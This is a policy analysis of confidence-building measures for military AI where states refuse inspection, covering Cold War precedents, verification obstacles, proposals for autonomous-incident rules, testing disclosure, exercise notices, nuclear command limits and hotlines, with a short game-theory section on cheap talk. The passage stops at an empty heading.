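# Confidence-building measures for military AI without full inspection

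## What confidence-building measures are, and why states refuse inspection of military AI

Confidence-building measures (CBMs) are steps states take to lower the risk of war by sharing information, communicating or following agreed conduct, without limiting the weapons they hold. Examples include a hotline between two defence ministries, advance notice of a missile test, and rules for how warships should behave when they meet. Governments and researchers now propose such measures for military artificial intelligence (AI), which armed forces are adopting for logistics, intelligence analysis, navigation, target identification and advice to commanders. CBMs appeal partly because states refuse the stricter alternative of letting rivals inspect their AI systems.

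### Origins and types

The idea took hold after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Washington and Moscow both accepted that war might come, but neither wanted an unintended one. In June 1963 they agreed to set up a hotline between their leaders, and in 1972 they signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules for their navies. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a report by Puscas for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), dates the term's entry into diplomatic language to 1975. That year 35 states signed the Helsinki Final Act, in which they voluntarily agreed to exchange information about major military activities, give notice of them and let others observe. Later European agreements added on-site inspection.

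Inspection therefore has a place in the CBM family. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), which Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre wrote for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, borrows a four-part list from the scholar Marie-France Desjardins: sharing information and communicating, admitting inspectors and observers, "rules of the road" for military operations, and limits on readiness and operations. Take away the inspectors and most of what people propose for AI comes in four forms:

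- data exchange, meaning regular reports of agreed facts about forces, budgets, policies or facilities;
- notification, meaning advance notice of a particular exercise, launch or deployment;
- communication, through hotlines and regular meetings between militaries;
- rules of conduct for forces that meet each other.

Arms control goes further than CBMs, because states agree not to develop, build, field or use some weapon, or some feature of it. A CBM may restrict where forces go, but under an agreement to keep drones out of a disputed strait, both sides keep all their drones, which they would not under a cap on numbers. When the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for AI incidents, Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classed both steps as CBMs because neither would restrain either country's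 AI work or shift the balance of power between them. Advocates treat this as an advantage. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) recommended accident-prevention measures to the two leaders, arguing that such measures would not put unrealistic constraints on military innovation.

Verification means finding out whether a state's statement is true or whether it has kept a promise. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) cites a UN definition that covers collecting and analysing information to judge whether a party is meeting its obligations. Inspection, the direct examination of a state's systems, code, models or sites by a rival or an outside body, is one way to verify, and satellites and spies are others. A CBM may or may not come with verification. Rivals can watch ships leave port for an announced naval exercise, but they mostly have to take a state's word that it tests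 its targeting software thoroughly.

*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Puscas, 2022), a UNIDIR paper, lists selective implementation, deception and changes of course after domestic politics shift as weaknesses of CBMs. It adds that CBMs are voluntary, which makes them hard to verify but has at times been the reason states joined and complied.

### What an inspector would be looking for

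Missiles are easier to inspect than AI models. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) uses this arrangement, which lasted thirteen years, as an example of two nuclear powers inspecting each other under a treaty. A banned missile was too big to leave the factory unnoticed, but a trained AI model is a file, made up largely of weights, the numbers that are set during training and determine what the model does. An engineer can copy the file to another site or replace it after the inspectors leave.

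*The GPT Dilemma* (2024) considers INF-style visits as a template for AI and concludes that inspectors would struggle to confirm even whether a weapons platform uses a particular model, because software is so easy to modify. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), inspectors in an AI data centre would find no physical traces that distinguish permitted from prohibited computations.

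Mittelsteadt describes two obstacles to inspecting the software. Machine learning produces programs that even talented engineers cannot decipher. Inspectors are also usually thought to need all of a drone's code to establish that AI does not control its decision to fire, since any unread part might contain the program that fires. Mittelsteadt proposes that the inspector instead examine only the subsystem that releases the weapon, trace where its instructions come from, and assume that every part left closed contains AI. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code, would then help to expose tampering after the visit. Mittelsteadt offers this scheme as a starting point for engineers. It addresses whether AI could fire the weapon, but reveals little about how well the AI can tell a warship from a ferry.

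Dual use is another obstacle to inspection. Sarin has no civilian purpose, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe, but the same cluster of chips can train both medical models and cyberweapons. An inspector who finds the chips learns very little and must still judge whether a capability is dangerous, which is harder than detecting a chemical. The rules for making that judgment would need constant revision because AI capabilities are superseded every 6 to 24 months.

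Governments also disagree about what they would be inspecting for. A common description of an autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports that states argued at length over those words in 2025, when the UN expert group met in Geneva for ten days. India, Japan and Singapore wanted all three functions in the description, but most others thought including "identify" would make it too narrow. The underlying disagreement was about which weapons an agreement should cover.

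The most promising technical work concerns very large computing projects. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of checking, from security features inside AI chips and taps on the cables between them to whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually become confident in such a system, though many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not been seriously stress-tested. The greater problem for military AI is that the scheme covers projects that use thousands of high-end chips for months, while Baker and colleagues note that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military applications. The scheme could therefore miss the software on a patrol boat, for example, even if it detected every very large training run.

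### Why states would refuse anyway

Even if engineers solved all of these problems, states would still have a reason to refuse inspection, because access that proves compliance also exposes weaknesses a rival could exploit. An inspector who can test the model that identifies ships for a naval drone can find out which ships it gets wrong. Daley (2026) makes the same point about data centres in *Proving the Negative*. To check that a training run stayed below an agreed size, a monitor might ask for chip inventories, usage records and network traffic. The monitor could then use these to work out how fast a state can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which buildings support national-security work. The inspected state also has to worry about what better analytical tools will extract from the same records in ten years.

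*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends building AI data centres away from sensitive military installations, so that close monitoring intrudes less on privacy. This could help with commercial AI, but not with systems that belong inside those installations.

States have also resisted inspection of other weapons. In early 1963, Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on all nuclear tests, while Washington wanted seven. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed intrusive checking. More recently, Russia suspended its participation in New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons. *Inspections Without Inspectors*, from the Federation of American Scientists, records Russia's continuing opposition to intrusive inspections, even though inspectors have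 decades of practice counting these weapons. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of an expert workshop, treats states' unwillingness to reveal the full scope of their military capabilities as a general limit on verification.

Limits on the technology itself seem just as unlikely. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, Washington and Beijing would not willingly give up the advantages of AI in any military capability outside nuclear weapons. If that is right, the realistic choice for most military AI is between no transparency and partial transparency, in which states disclose some facts, such as policy, testing procedures or planned exercises, but keep the systems themselves closed.

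### What could go wrong

Suppose state A keeps an uncrewed patrol vessel in waters that state B also claims. Jamming has cut the vessel's radio link, so it is running on its own program. When a frigate from B appears, the vessel's software mistakes a radar return for a collision risk, turns to avoid it, and heads straight for the frigate at thirty knots. Nobody in A ordered the turn or can call it off. The frigate's captain sees a fast, possibly armed craft and has about four minutes to respond.

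B's captain may mistake a malfunction for an attack. CNAS notes that when an autonomous system fires on another country's forces, those forces cannot tell whether the leaders who deployed it meant to send a signal or its software failed. Human crews create the same doubt, since they too exceed their orders. But a human officer can use common sense to interpret an instruction such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war". Horowitz and Scharre thought in 2021 that no machine could do this. AI models have since become far better at interpreting such orders, but B's captain still cannot know how this vessel would apply one. Timing also matters, because a drone that strays over a border, one of the examples in Puscas, is a nuisance in a quiet month but may be much more serious in a crisis.

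If the frigate had an uncrewed escort that fired on anything within a set distance, and A's vessel had a rule to fire back, the exchange could be over before the captain could give an order. In the extreme form of this, combat is so fast that commanders hand control to machines because the other side has, even if they would rather not. Chinese writers call this a battlefield "singularity", and some Americans call it "hyperwar". Trading algorithms, some with quite simple rules, have already produced unexpected interactions of this kind. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, describes how a state that feared losing a conventional war before it had time to think might adopt riskier nuclear postures, such as launching on warning of an attack.

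A's vessel may have misread its radar because A, believing that B was about to field a similar vessel, sent it to sea before finishing test and evaluation (T&E), the procedures by which a military checks that a system works as intended. B, seeing A's vessel at sea, then has the same reason to hurry. CNAS calls this a "race to the bottom" on safety and expects the pressure to be worst just before and during wars. The Texas article makes the fair counterargument that militaries want systems that work, and that the difficulty of validating AI is a key obstacle to its adoption in the American armed forces. The size of the danger therefore depends on whether fear of a rival outweighs ordinary institutional caution, which probably differs between countries.

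The last danger is that states will misjudge what military AI can do. B can count A's ships in a satellite photograph but cannot see how good their software is. B may provoke A because it underestimates the software, or arm in a panic because A is bluffing about it. Governments can also misjudge their own systems, and operators who trust a system too much stop looking for its errors. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an American nuclear attack, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as a malfunction. The system used no machine learning, and a more impressive one might have been harder to doubt. AI might also improve intelligence-gathering so much that states judge each other's strength better than before, as CNAS acknowledges.

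Nobody can say with much confidence how likely any of this is. According to the article on strategic stability, the evidence for an empirical assessment does not yet exist, at least for nuclear forces, because they are at too early a stage of integrating AI.

### The question

Some of these dangers look easier to reduce than others while the systems stay closed. In the frigate example, an inspection of the vessel's code the previous spring would do little to help the captain, who needs to know whether A intended the turn, what the vessel will do next, and whom to call. A could supply some of this information without opening the system to inspection, and B can observe some of it because the vessel's behaviour is visible from outside. Poor testing and misjudged capability are less promising targets, because the relevant facts are inside the closed system.

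The evidence on this is of several kinds, each with its own limits. Expert designs describe what states could do, but don't show that states would do it or that it would work. Theory can identify when a rival has reason to believe an unverified statement, but only under assumptions about what each side wants. The Cold War record covers real events, although the crews and commanders were all human. Official texts establish what governments were willing to sign, which may differ from what they do in practice. Surveys and wargames come closest to testing how people would react to an AI incident, but participants know the incident isn't real.

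## Expert proposals: what rivals could disclose, announce and agree

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre published the first full set of CBMs for military AI in a 2021 report for CNAS. The measures covered encounters between autonomous systems (machines that, once activated, select some of their own actions without further human instruction), the testing of military AI, and nuclear weapons. Horowitz and Scharre described the drawbacks of each idea, called the list preliminary, and did not advocate any item on it. Such caution is appropriate because whether a measure works depends on how rivals behave after agreeing to it, which its design cannot show.

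Later writers have mostly extended the list. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, think it may be too early for arms control because countries are still working out what they want from AI in national security, but that CBMs are available now. Puscas's 2024 UNIDIR report, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, lists ten ideas, from national AI strategies to a code of conduct for autonomous weapons. UNIDIR then asked governments to rate them.

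Puscas also reproduces a useful test from a UN expert group on outer space. Anyone who proposes a measure should be able to say who would do what, when, how and why, and how someone else could confirm they did it. Most proposals for AI are clear about what each state would do, but they differ much more in whether a rival could confirm it.

### Rules for encounters

The most developed idea in the CNAS report is an "international autonomous incidents agreement", which borrows from the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. States would agree on how their autonomous ships and aircraft behave around foreign forces. They would also tell each other about planned deployments in disputed areas and keep a military channel open for questions, perhaps with a hotline for incidents in progress.

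A's patrol vessel misread its radar and turned towards B's frigate. Under such an agreement, A might have told B in May that it would run autonomous vessels in the disputed waters in June. The rules might require each vessel to stay at least 500 metres from any foreign warship and to hold its course once it came within two miles of one. (Horowitz and Scharre don't suggest distances, and negotiators would have to settle them.) A would keep the vessel's code, sensors and mission to itself.

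B could still tell whether the vessel obeyed, because B's own radar measures distance and course. For Horowitz and Scharre, the main attraction of rules about behaviour is that outsiders can see what a machine does even when they cannot read its program. But if negotiators instead required a human to supervise the vessel at all times, B would have no way to check.

The agreement would not have prevented the turn, since the software made a mistake. But the frigate's captain would have known that the turn broke a rule and whom to call about it. That would have helped somewhat, although an attacker would also break the rule.

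Horowitz and Scharre find an older precedent in maritime prize law, which began in the 12th century. Warships and privateers operated far from anyone who could give them orders, so European states developed rules on which ships they could attack, how ships identified themselves, when they could seize cargo and how they had to treat crews. An autonomous vessel without a radio link is in a similar position, because its owner has to decide how it will behave before it leaves port.

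Horowitz and Scharre's main objection is that a state may gain by breaking the rules. Submarines in the First World War could obey prize law only by surfacing, which exposed them to attack, and the result was unrestricted submarine warfare. A state with drones designed to attack at close range would have a similar reason to break a 500-metre rule. Horowitz and Scharre would prefer self-enforcing rules, like the ban on fake surrenders, which armies have reason to keep because an enemy who has been tricked may stop accepting real ones. They also concede that incidents between American and Chinese forces continued after the two countries signed agreements on air and sea encounters in 1998 and 2014.

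The case for confidence-building measures may be strongest where forces are new to the equipment. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) proposes such measures for uncrewed systems in the Indo-Pacific, partly because most militaries have little experience operating these systems.

A state that cannot get an agreement could still announce how its own systems will behave. The example in the 2021 report is a warning that an autonomous ship will fire back if someone fires at it. The warning would reveal one rule of engagement but not how the ship detects an attack. If every state gave this warning and also programmed its systems never to fire first (a "shoot-second" posture), in principle no autonomous system would start a fight. Horowitz and Scharre compare such a state to a driver who announces that she will keep to the right and suggests that everyone else do the same.

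It works, they say, only if both sides want to avoid a clash and each believes the other. Some declarations are not believable, such as a leader's claim to have built a machine that will start a war automatically and that nobody can stop. It is also hard to decide what counts as being fired at. A ship following a shoot-second rule will still shoot first if it mistakes a flare for a missile. B can check the rule only when a ship fires, and by then the two governments will probably disagree about who started it.

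#### Marking and closed areas

Another idea is to mark autonomous systems with paint, lights, flags or a radio signal so that others know how autonomous they are. Fighter pilots already signal in a similar way when they sometimes tip a wing to show a rival the missiles underneath. States could also make known that certain types of craft always behave in a certain way, much as some types of aircraft can carry nuclear weapons and others cannot.

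Unlike the missiles under the wing, however, a painted stripe can be false, because the owner chooses what to paint. Horowitz and Scharre accept that marking needs strong incentives for honesty and few for deception, which would be hard to arrange. If one state holds fire against crewed ships, for instance, its rival has a reason to make its own drones look crewed.

Unlike some missiles, autonomy has no physical signature that inspectors could measure. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors under the INF Treaty used the neutrons given off by the warheads to distinguish the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked identical from outside.

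Even honest marks could mislead. Many systems switch between modes, so a single label for "level of autonomy" may not stay accurate. Operators have caused accidents by misunderstanding their own automated equipment, and a foreign captain watching from a distance would be more likely to misunderstand it. Horowitz and Scharre warn that a signal people trust but misunderstand could be at least as dangerous as no signal.

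States could also agree to keep autonomous systems out of certain places, such as a demilitarised zone, an airliner route or waters that two countries claim. Such an agreement would reveal only where a state will not send these systems. But the riskiest places are usually disputed, and a government may fear that withdrawing its drones will look like giving up its claim. Horowitz and Scharre therefore expect closed areas to work best where both sides already accept that a dispute exists and have some arrangement for avoiding clashes.

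Drafting is also a problem, because B can see a drone inside the closed area but cannot easily tell whether it is autonomous or remotely piloted. A ban on all uncrewed craft would be much easier to police, but it would require each side to give up more.

### Testing, and the dilemma it creates

Better-tested vessels would make fewer of the mistakes that these rules address. Horowitz and Scharre propose three levels of cooperation on test and evaluation (T&E).

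At the lowest level, a country's leaders publicly commit to rigorous testing of military AI, preferably while spending money on it. Rivals learn something about the government's priorities but nothing about any particular system. The statement may be more useful at home, where officials who want more testing can quote it to colleagues who want to move faster. It is easy for an honest government to make, but a dishonest one could also make it and then skip the tests.

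A government willing to do more could publish its procedures, such as which office approves a system, at what stages, and after what kinds of trial, while keeping the results and the system's capabilities secret. The United States already does something similar with legal reviews of new weapons, urging other countries to carry them out but not sharing its own reviews of specific weapons. Puscas includes a version of this in UNIDIR's list, with states publishing the steps of a legal review and the departments involved.

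The most ambitious level is an international standard for what counts as adequate testing. Horowitz and Scharre admit that nobody could enforce or verify such a standard. They see it mainly as something like-minded states could jointly support.

All three levels face the same dilemma, because helping a rival make its weapons safer can also make them more effective. Suppose B publishes its procedures, and A learns from them that it should test ship-recognition software in fog. A does so, finds that its software confuses ferries with warships, and fixes the fault. Ferries are now safer around A's vessels, but B's warships are in more danger because A's vessels can now find them in fog. Horowitz and Scharre say that each state would have to weigh the danger of a rival's unreliable weapons against the danger of its effective ones.

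The answer partly depends on how likely war is. If B thinks war with A is very unlikely, it can expect most of the harm from A's vessels to come from accidents, so it should want A to test them well. As war becomes more likely, B has more to fear from weapons that work, and A will feel more pressure to cut its tests short. So an exchange on testing probably has to happen while relations are calm.

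Horowitz and Scharre suggest that states could limit the risk by sharing only how their testing bureaucracy works, without technical detail. This helps, but it also gives up some of the safety benefit, because the detail that would make a rival's weapons more effective is often the same detail that would make them safer.

Participants in a 2023 workshop held by OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab were more hopeful about separating safety from performance. Their proceedings, also called *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, deal with foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, and treat the two as different lines of research. For example, a model's knowledge of nuclear physics is a capability, while its refusal to explain bomb-building is a safety feature. If safety and performance can be separated this way, a laboratory can share its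 safety methods without helping anyone build a more powerful model.

This seems right for chatbots but much less so for weapons. A patrol vessel's ability to tell a ferry from a warship is both a safety feature and a military capability.

The workshop's own list of measures reflects its interest in commercial models:

- system cards, which are documents describing what a model can do and where it fails;
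- reports on incidents, and crisis hotlines;
- watermarks and other ways to show where a piece of content came from;
- joint red teaming, in which people attack a model to find its flaws, and table-top exercises;
- shared datasets and evaluations.

Companies would have to carry out many of these measures, since most developers of foundation models are not governments. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face helped write the paper. Including companies adds to the 2021 proposals, which concern what governments and their armed forces do. A defence ministry that buys its model from a company may not know enough about it to report on it without the company's help.

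There is some Chinese interest in this kind of exchange. Xiao (2025), in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, names AI safety principles and best practices as low-sensitivity subjects that Washington and Beijing could discuss, once each has marked off the areas where it will not cooperate. Xiao adds that neither side should keep enlarging those areas. Under this approach, the two governments may well agree to discuss general principles, but almost certainly not test results for a naval drone.

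### Adapting the Vienna Document

In *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Miotto (2025) doubts that adversaries will share anything about their software, even a system card. Researchers are also unsure how far anyone can test such systems, so it is unclear what a state could truthfully certify.

Miotto, who works at the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), suggests looking at the hardware instead. If a state sends a drone with autonomous navigation to its border, the neighbours may care less about how well the software works than about why the drone is there and whether the state's military posture has changed. The state can answer those questions without opening the software. The OSCE already has a set of procedures for asking them, the Vienna Document 2011, under which member states exchange information about their armed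 forces. It does not cover AI, but Miotto thinks states could apply several of its provisions to AI voluntarily:

- **Defence planning.** States already report their plans for the size, training and equipment of their forces, with the related doctrine and budgets. They would add estimates of spending on military AI, the AI-equipped weapons they intend to buy, and any new doctrine for using them. Other states could ask for clarification and raise the subject at the OSCE's yearly review meeting or its seminar on military doctrine.
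- **Incidents.** Each state has a point of contact for dangerous military incidents. If an AI-equipped drone strayed over a border, its owner would explain what had happened, and the other state could demand an explanation. States would then share the location, the type of system and the nature of the failure through a common database.
- **Demonstrations.** A state that deploys a new type of major weapon must already show it to the others. With an AI-equipped armoured vehicle, it might let them watch the vehicle plan a route and adjust it on the way. The algorithm and training data would remain secret.

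Miotto cites cyber security as evidence that states might accept this. OSCE states adopted sixteen voluntary measures between 2013 and 2016, including exchanges on doctrine and strategy, even though cyber capabilities are at least as secret as military AI. But research on those measures suggests that unfriendly states are unlikely to let each other observe cyber exercises, so Miotto leaves out the Vienna Document's chapter on observers as too intrusive.

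Miotto does not expect states to update the Vienna Document soon, given Russia's war against Ukraine, and acknowledges that most of the discussion is among like-minded countries, which presumably need reassurance least. The proposal leaves out warships and nuclear command systems because the Vienna Document does. It would not cover A's patrol vessel unless the two navies copied the approach themselves.

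Demonstrations can mislead because the host chooses the road, the weather and the vehicle. Visitors who see an impressive performance may leave with a less accurate estimate of the system than they had before. Written reports can also mislead unintentionally. Puscas notes that states sometimes file incorrect declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention because officials are short of time or agencies fail to coordinate. A rival who notices such an error may think it was deliberate.

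#### What notice of an exercise might contain

Miotto concentrates on neglected parts of the Vienna Document. The same approach suggests what a notice for an AI-enabled exercise would contain, though Miotto does not draft one. An ordinary notice gives dates, places and forces. When machines make some of the decisions, the other side also needs to know how those machines will respond to anyone they encounter and what they will do if they lose contact with their operators.

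In an invented example, State A notifies State B on 2 March that it will hold a naval exercise from 13 to 17 April with six uncrewed surface vessels and one crewed command ship. They will practise patrols and formation sailing in daylight, in A's coastal waters and at least 20 nautical miles from the disputed zone. AI will handle navigation, collision avoidance and keeping formation. The uncrewed vessels will carry no ammunition. Each vessel will stay at least one nautical mile from foreign ships, and an officer on the command ship can stop any vessel. If a vessel loses its radio link, it will stop within three minutes and show two red lights. State B can contact A's naval duty officer at any hour, by telephone or on the agreed radio frequency. State A does not disclose the vessels' software, sensors, training data or test results.

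From a ship or a satellite, B could check the dates, the area, the number of vessels and the distance they keep, but not whether the magazines are empty or the officer's stop button works. Even so, a captain who has read the notice would know that a vessel lying still with two red lights has probably lost its link.

The line about the radio link might also make A hesitate to send the notice, because B would learn from it that anyone who jams the link can stop the vessel and perhaps tow it away. A could leave the line out, but it is one of the most useful parts of the notice. Partial transparency will often involve this trade-off, because facts that help a rival interpret a machine may also help the rival defeat it.

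### Nuclear command, cyberattacks and a hotline

Nuclear weapons are the one area where Horowitz and Scharre propose limits on the use of AI itself. The nuclear powers would agree that humans must control every decision to launch. This would rule out a "dead hand", a system that retaliates automatically if an attack kills the country's leaders.

A serious objection to this is that a government that fears losing its leadership in a first strike may want automatic retaliation. The Soviet Union reportedly built a partly automatic system, Perimeter, for this reason. If such a government gave up its system, it might feel more pressure to launch early, possibly on a false alarm. It might also refuse to sign the agreement, or sign and cheat. Horowitz and Scharre think cheating would do the other parties little harm, since most states would sign only if the rule already matched their practice. But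 then the agreement would mostly formalize what states already do.

They also suggest a ban on uncrewed submarines, bombers and fighters that carry nuclear weapons. As far as they knew in 2021, no state had deployed any.

More recent proposals concern attacks on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, sensors, networks and procedures through which a state detects a nuclear attack and orders the use of its own nuclear weapons. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) points out that AI-enabled non-nuclear weapons could target NC3. A state whose warning network suddenly stops working may conclude that a nuclear strike is coming.

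In September 2026, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai published proposals for confidence-building measures in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Both have taken part in a Track II dialogue (unofficial talks between experts from rival states) that Brookings and Tsinghua University have convened since 2019. Experts in such talks cannot commit their governments, which Horowitz and Scharre say keeps the risks of Track II low but also limits what it can achieve.

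#### Limits on attacks

According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), Sisson argues that only humans should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's NC3 or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous program might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, leaving the victim with the same doubt as the frigate's captain. Jiang wants explicit red lines that prohibit AI from independently deciding to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and that also protect energy, finance and healthcare.

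Sisson's rule would still let a human order the attack, which makes the rule easier for militaries to accept but also means that compliance is harder to check. If B's technicians find hostile code in an early-warning network, they have evidence of an intrusion, but the code is unlikely to show whether an officer approved the attack. A ban on all cyber operations against NC3 would be simpler to check, because any intrusion would break it. But both countries would have to give up spying on those networks, which neither seems likely to do.

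The rule would also bind only two countries. SIPRI warns that AI could give states with limited technology, including some without nuclear weapons, new ways to disrupt an adversary's forces.

#### A shared definition

Jiang also worries that Washington and Beijing could both promise "meaningful human control" but mean different things by it. One might require an officer to study each target, while the other might allow an officer eight seconds to approve a list. Jiang therefore asks for a shared definition.

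FAS's *AI x Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication* (2025) summarises a workshop whose participants noted that four of the five major nuclear powers had stated that humans should control nuclear decisions, but that nobody had agreed on what this means in practice.

Progress has been slow even between friendly experts. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams decided to write parallel glossaries, one American and one Chinese. Brookings added nine terms to its *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) in March 2025 and one more in January 2026. Jiang acknowledges some of the difficulty and, in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, calls for more research on actual military applications to establish what meaningful human control looks like.

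A useful definition would probably have to say which decisions it covers, how much time and information the person must have, and whether they can stop the machine afterwards. It would also have to deal with automation bias, the tendency to trust an answer because a machine gave it. Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) proposes that both governments formally acknowledge this shared danger.

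Some diplomats doubt that definitions need to come before CBMs. Puscas reports that participants at a 2024 UNIDIR workshop pointed out that states had developed CBMs for outer space without ever defining a space weapon. The comparison works for measures such as notices and hotlines, which do not depend on a precise definition, but less well for promises of human control, because their content depends entirely on what that disputed term means.

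#### A military hotline for AI incidents

Jiang also proposes a dedicated hotline between the two militaries. In Jiang's scenario, one country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity on its networks. The other country's systems treat the response as an attack and retaliate before anyone understands what has happened. With a hotline, an officer could say that the operation was an accident, that nobody authorised it, or that an investigation is under way, without having to explain how the system works.

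The other side might not answer a call. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by AsiaOne, notes that Chinese officials refused to take American calls during the spy-balloon incident of February 2023. She thinks Beijing may need days to settle on a response, whereas Jiang's scenario allows minutes. A caller can also lie, or may not know what happened. In the first half-hour of an incident, the only true answer an officer can give may be "we are still investigating", which an attacker would also give.

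Regular meetings might make the calls more useful. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing dialogue that draws on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, the 1998 arrangement under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. They argue that such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some practical value in attending. Officers who had already discussed what an AI incident might look like would have less to explain during one. The 2021 CNAS report similarly argues for private military talks, where officers can ask questions with less worry about looking weak in public. It concedes that such talks are hardest to hold when they are most needed.

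Neither government had publicly endorsed the Sisson and Jiang proposals when they appeared. Later that month the two governments agreed on a channel for AI incidents, but Lonergan notes that it has no means of enforcement or verification.

Experts disagree about how much more to ask for. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* reports that the former American official Chris McGuire wants the talks to produce modest constraints on both countries' AI. The analyst Paul Triolo would settle for a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines on matters such as AI-enabled cyber operations and autonomous military escalation. Even this, according to the Brookings article, is more than the next phase can deliver. UNIDIR's head, Robin Geiss, went further than either. He told the South China Morning Post that a global convention was unrealistic, but raised the idea of a moratorium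 on crossing certain technical thresholds, which scientists would define. Such a moratorium would be arms control and would bring back the problem of inspecting software.

### How the proposals compare

The table compares the main proposals. The last column applies to a rival with ordinary radar, satellites and intelligence but no access to the system itself.

| Proposal | Danger it addresses | What a state reveals | Could a rival notice a breach? |
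|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous incidents agreement | Accidental clashes at sea or in the air | How its systems behave near foreign forces; planned deployments | Usually, if the rules concern movement |
| Shoot-second posture | Machines starting an exchange of fire | One rule of engagement | Only after a system fires, and the facts may be in dispute |
| Marking | Misreading a machine's behaviour | How much the machine decides for itself | Rarely |
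| Closed areas | Clashes in disputed or crowded places | Where it will not send autonomous systems | Yes, if the ban covers all uncrewed craft; otherwise with difficulty |
| Public commitment to testing, or a common standard | Accidents with poorly tested systems | Its priorities, or the standard it claims to follow | No |
| Published testing procedures | Accidents with poorly tested systems | Offices, stages and types of test | Hardly ever |
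| Defence-planning exchange | Misjudged intentions and capabilities | Budgets, doctrine and planned purchases | Partly, by comparison with other intelligence |
| Demonstration of new weapons | Misjudged capabilities | The hardware at work in chosen conditions | It would notice a missing demonstration, but perhaps not a flattering one |
| Notice of an AI-enabled exercise | Mistaking an exercise for an attack | Dates, area, forces and expected behaviour | Mostly |
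| Incident reports | Mistaking an accident for an attack | That a system failed, and roughly how | It may know of the incident, but not the cause |
| Human control of nuclear launch | Launch through machine error | A statement about its procedures | No |
| Human authority over cyberattacks on NC3 | A cyberattack that no human ordered | A statement about who gives the order | It may detect the attack, but not who ordered it |
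| Shared definition of human control | Different practices under the same words | What it counts as control | Only when combined with another promise, and then rarely |
| Military hotline for AI incidents | Mistaking an accident for an attack | Its explanation of an incident in progress | It would notice an unanswered call, but not a false explanation in time |

Romansky (2025), in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence*, divides the measures differently. Capability-based measures, such as data exchange, deal with technical and physical facts, while behaviour-based measures, such as hotlines and structured dialogues, deal with how governments communicate. This is a sensible way to organise a negotiation, but it does not predict which promises a rival can check. B can test budget figures, which concern capabilities, at least roughly against other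 intelligence, but it may have to act on a hotline message, which is behaviour, before it can test it.

Where the promised action takes place matters more. The promises that would do most to reduce careless testing and unauthorised attacks concern activity inside A's own offices and networks, so B mainly has to take them on trust. B will want to know whether A would have made the same promise even if it did not intend to keep it.

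## Theory: what an unverified statement can tell a rival

Suppose A's patrol vessel rams B's frigate, and A's defence minister telephones to say that the software failed. A loses nothing by making the call, whether or not the minister is telling the truth. Game theorists call such statements cheap talk, and there is a good argument that B should ignore them. A government would say "accident" if its software had failed, but also if it had ordered the ramming, because either way it would want B to hold its fire. If A would say the same thing in both cases, the call gives B no reason to change its mind about what happened.

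The argument also applies to states that would rather cooperate. Suppose two governments are each deciding whether to field autonomous weapons before testing them properly. Each values the outcome at 9 if both hold back and at 7 if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 8. Each would hold back if it were sure the other would, since 9 is better than 8. But if A decides to field its weapons for fear that B will field its own, A still does better when B holds back (8 instead of 7), so A will promise restraint whatever it intends. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness 2000) quotes the economist Robert Aumann's conclusion that in a game of this type an agreement to cooperate "conveys no information about what the players will do".

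### When words carry information

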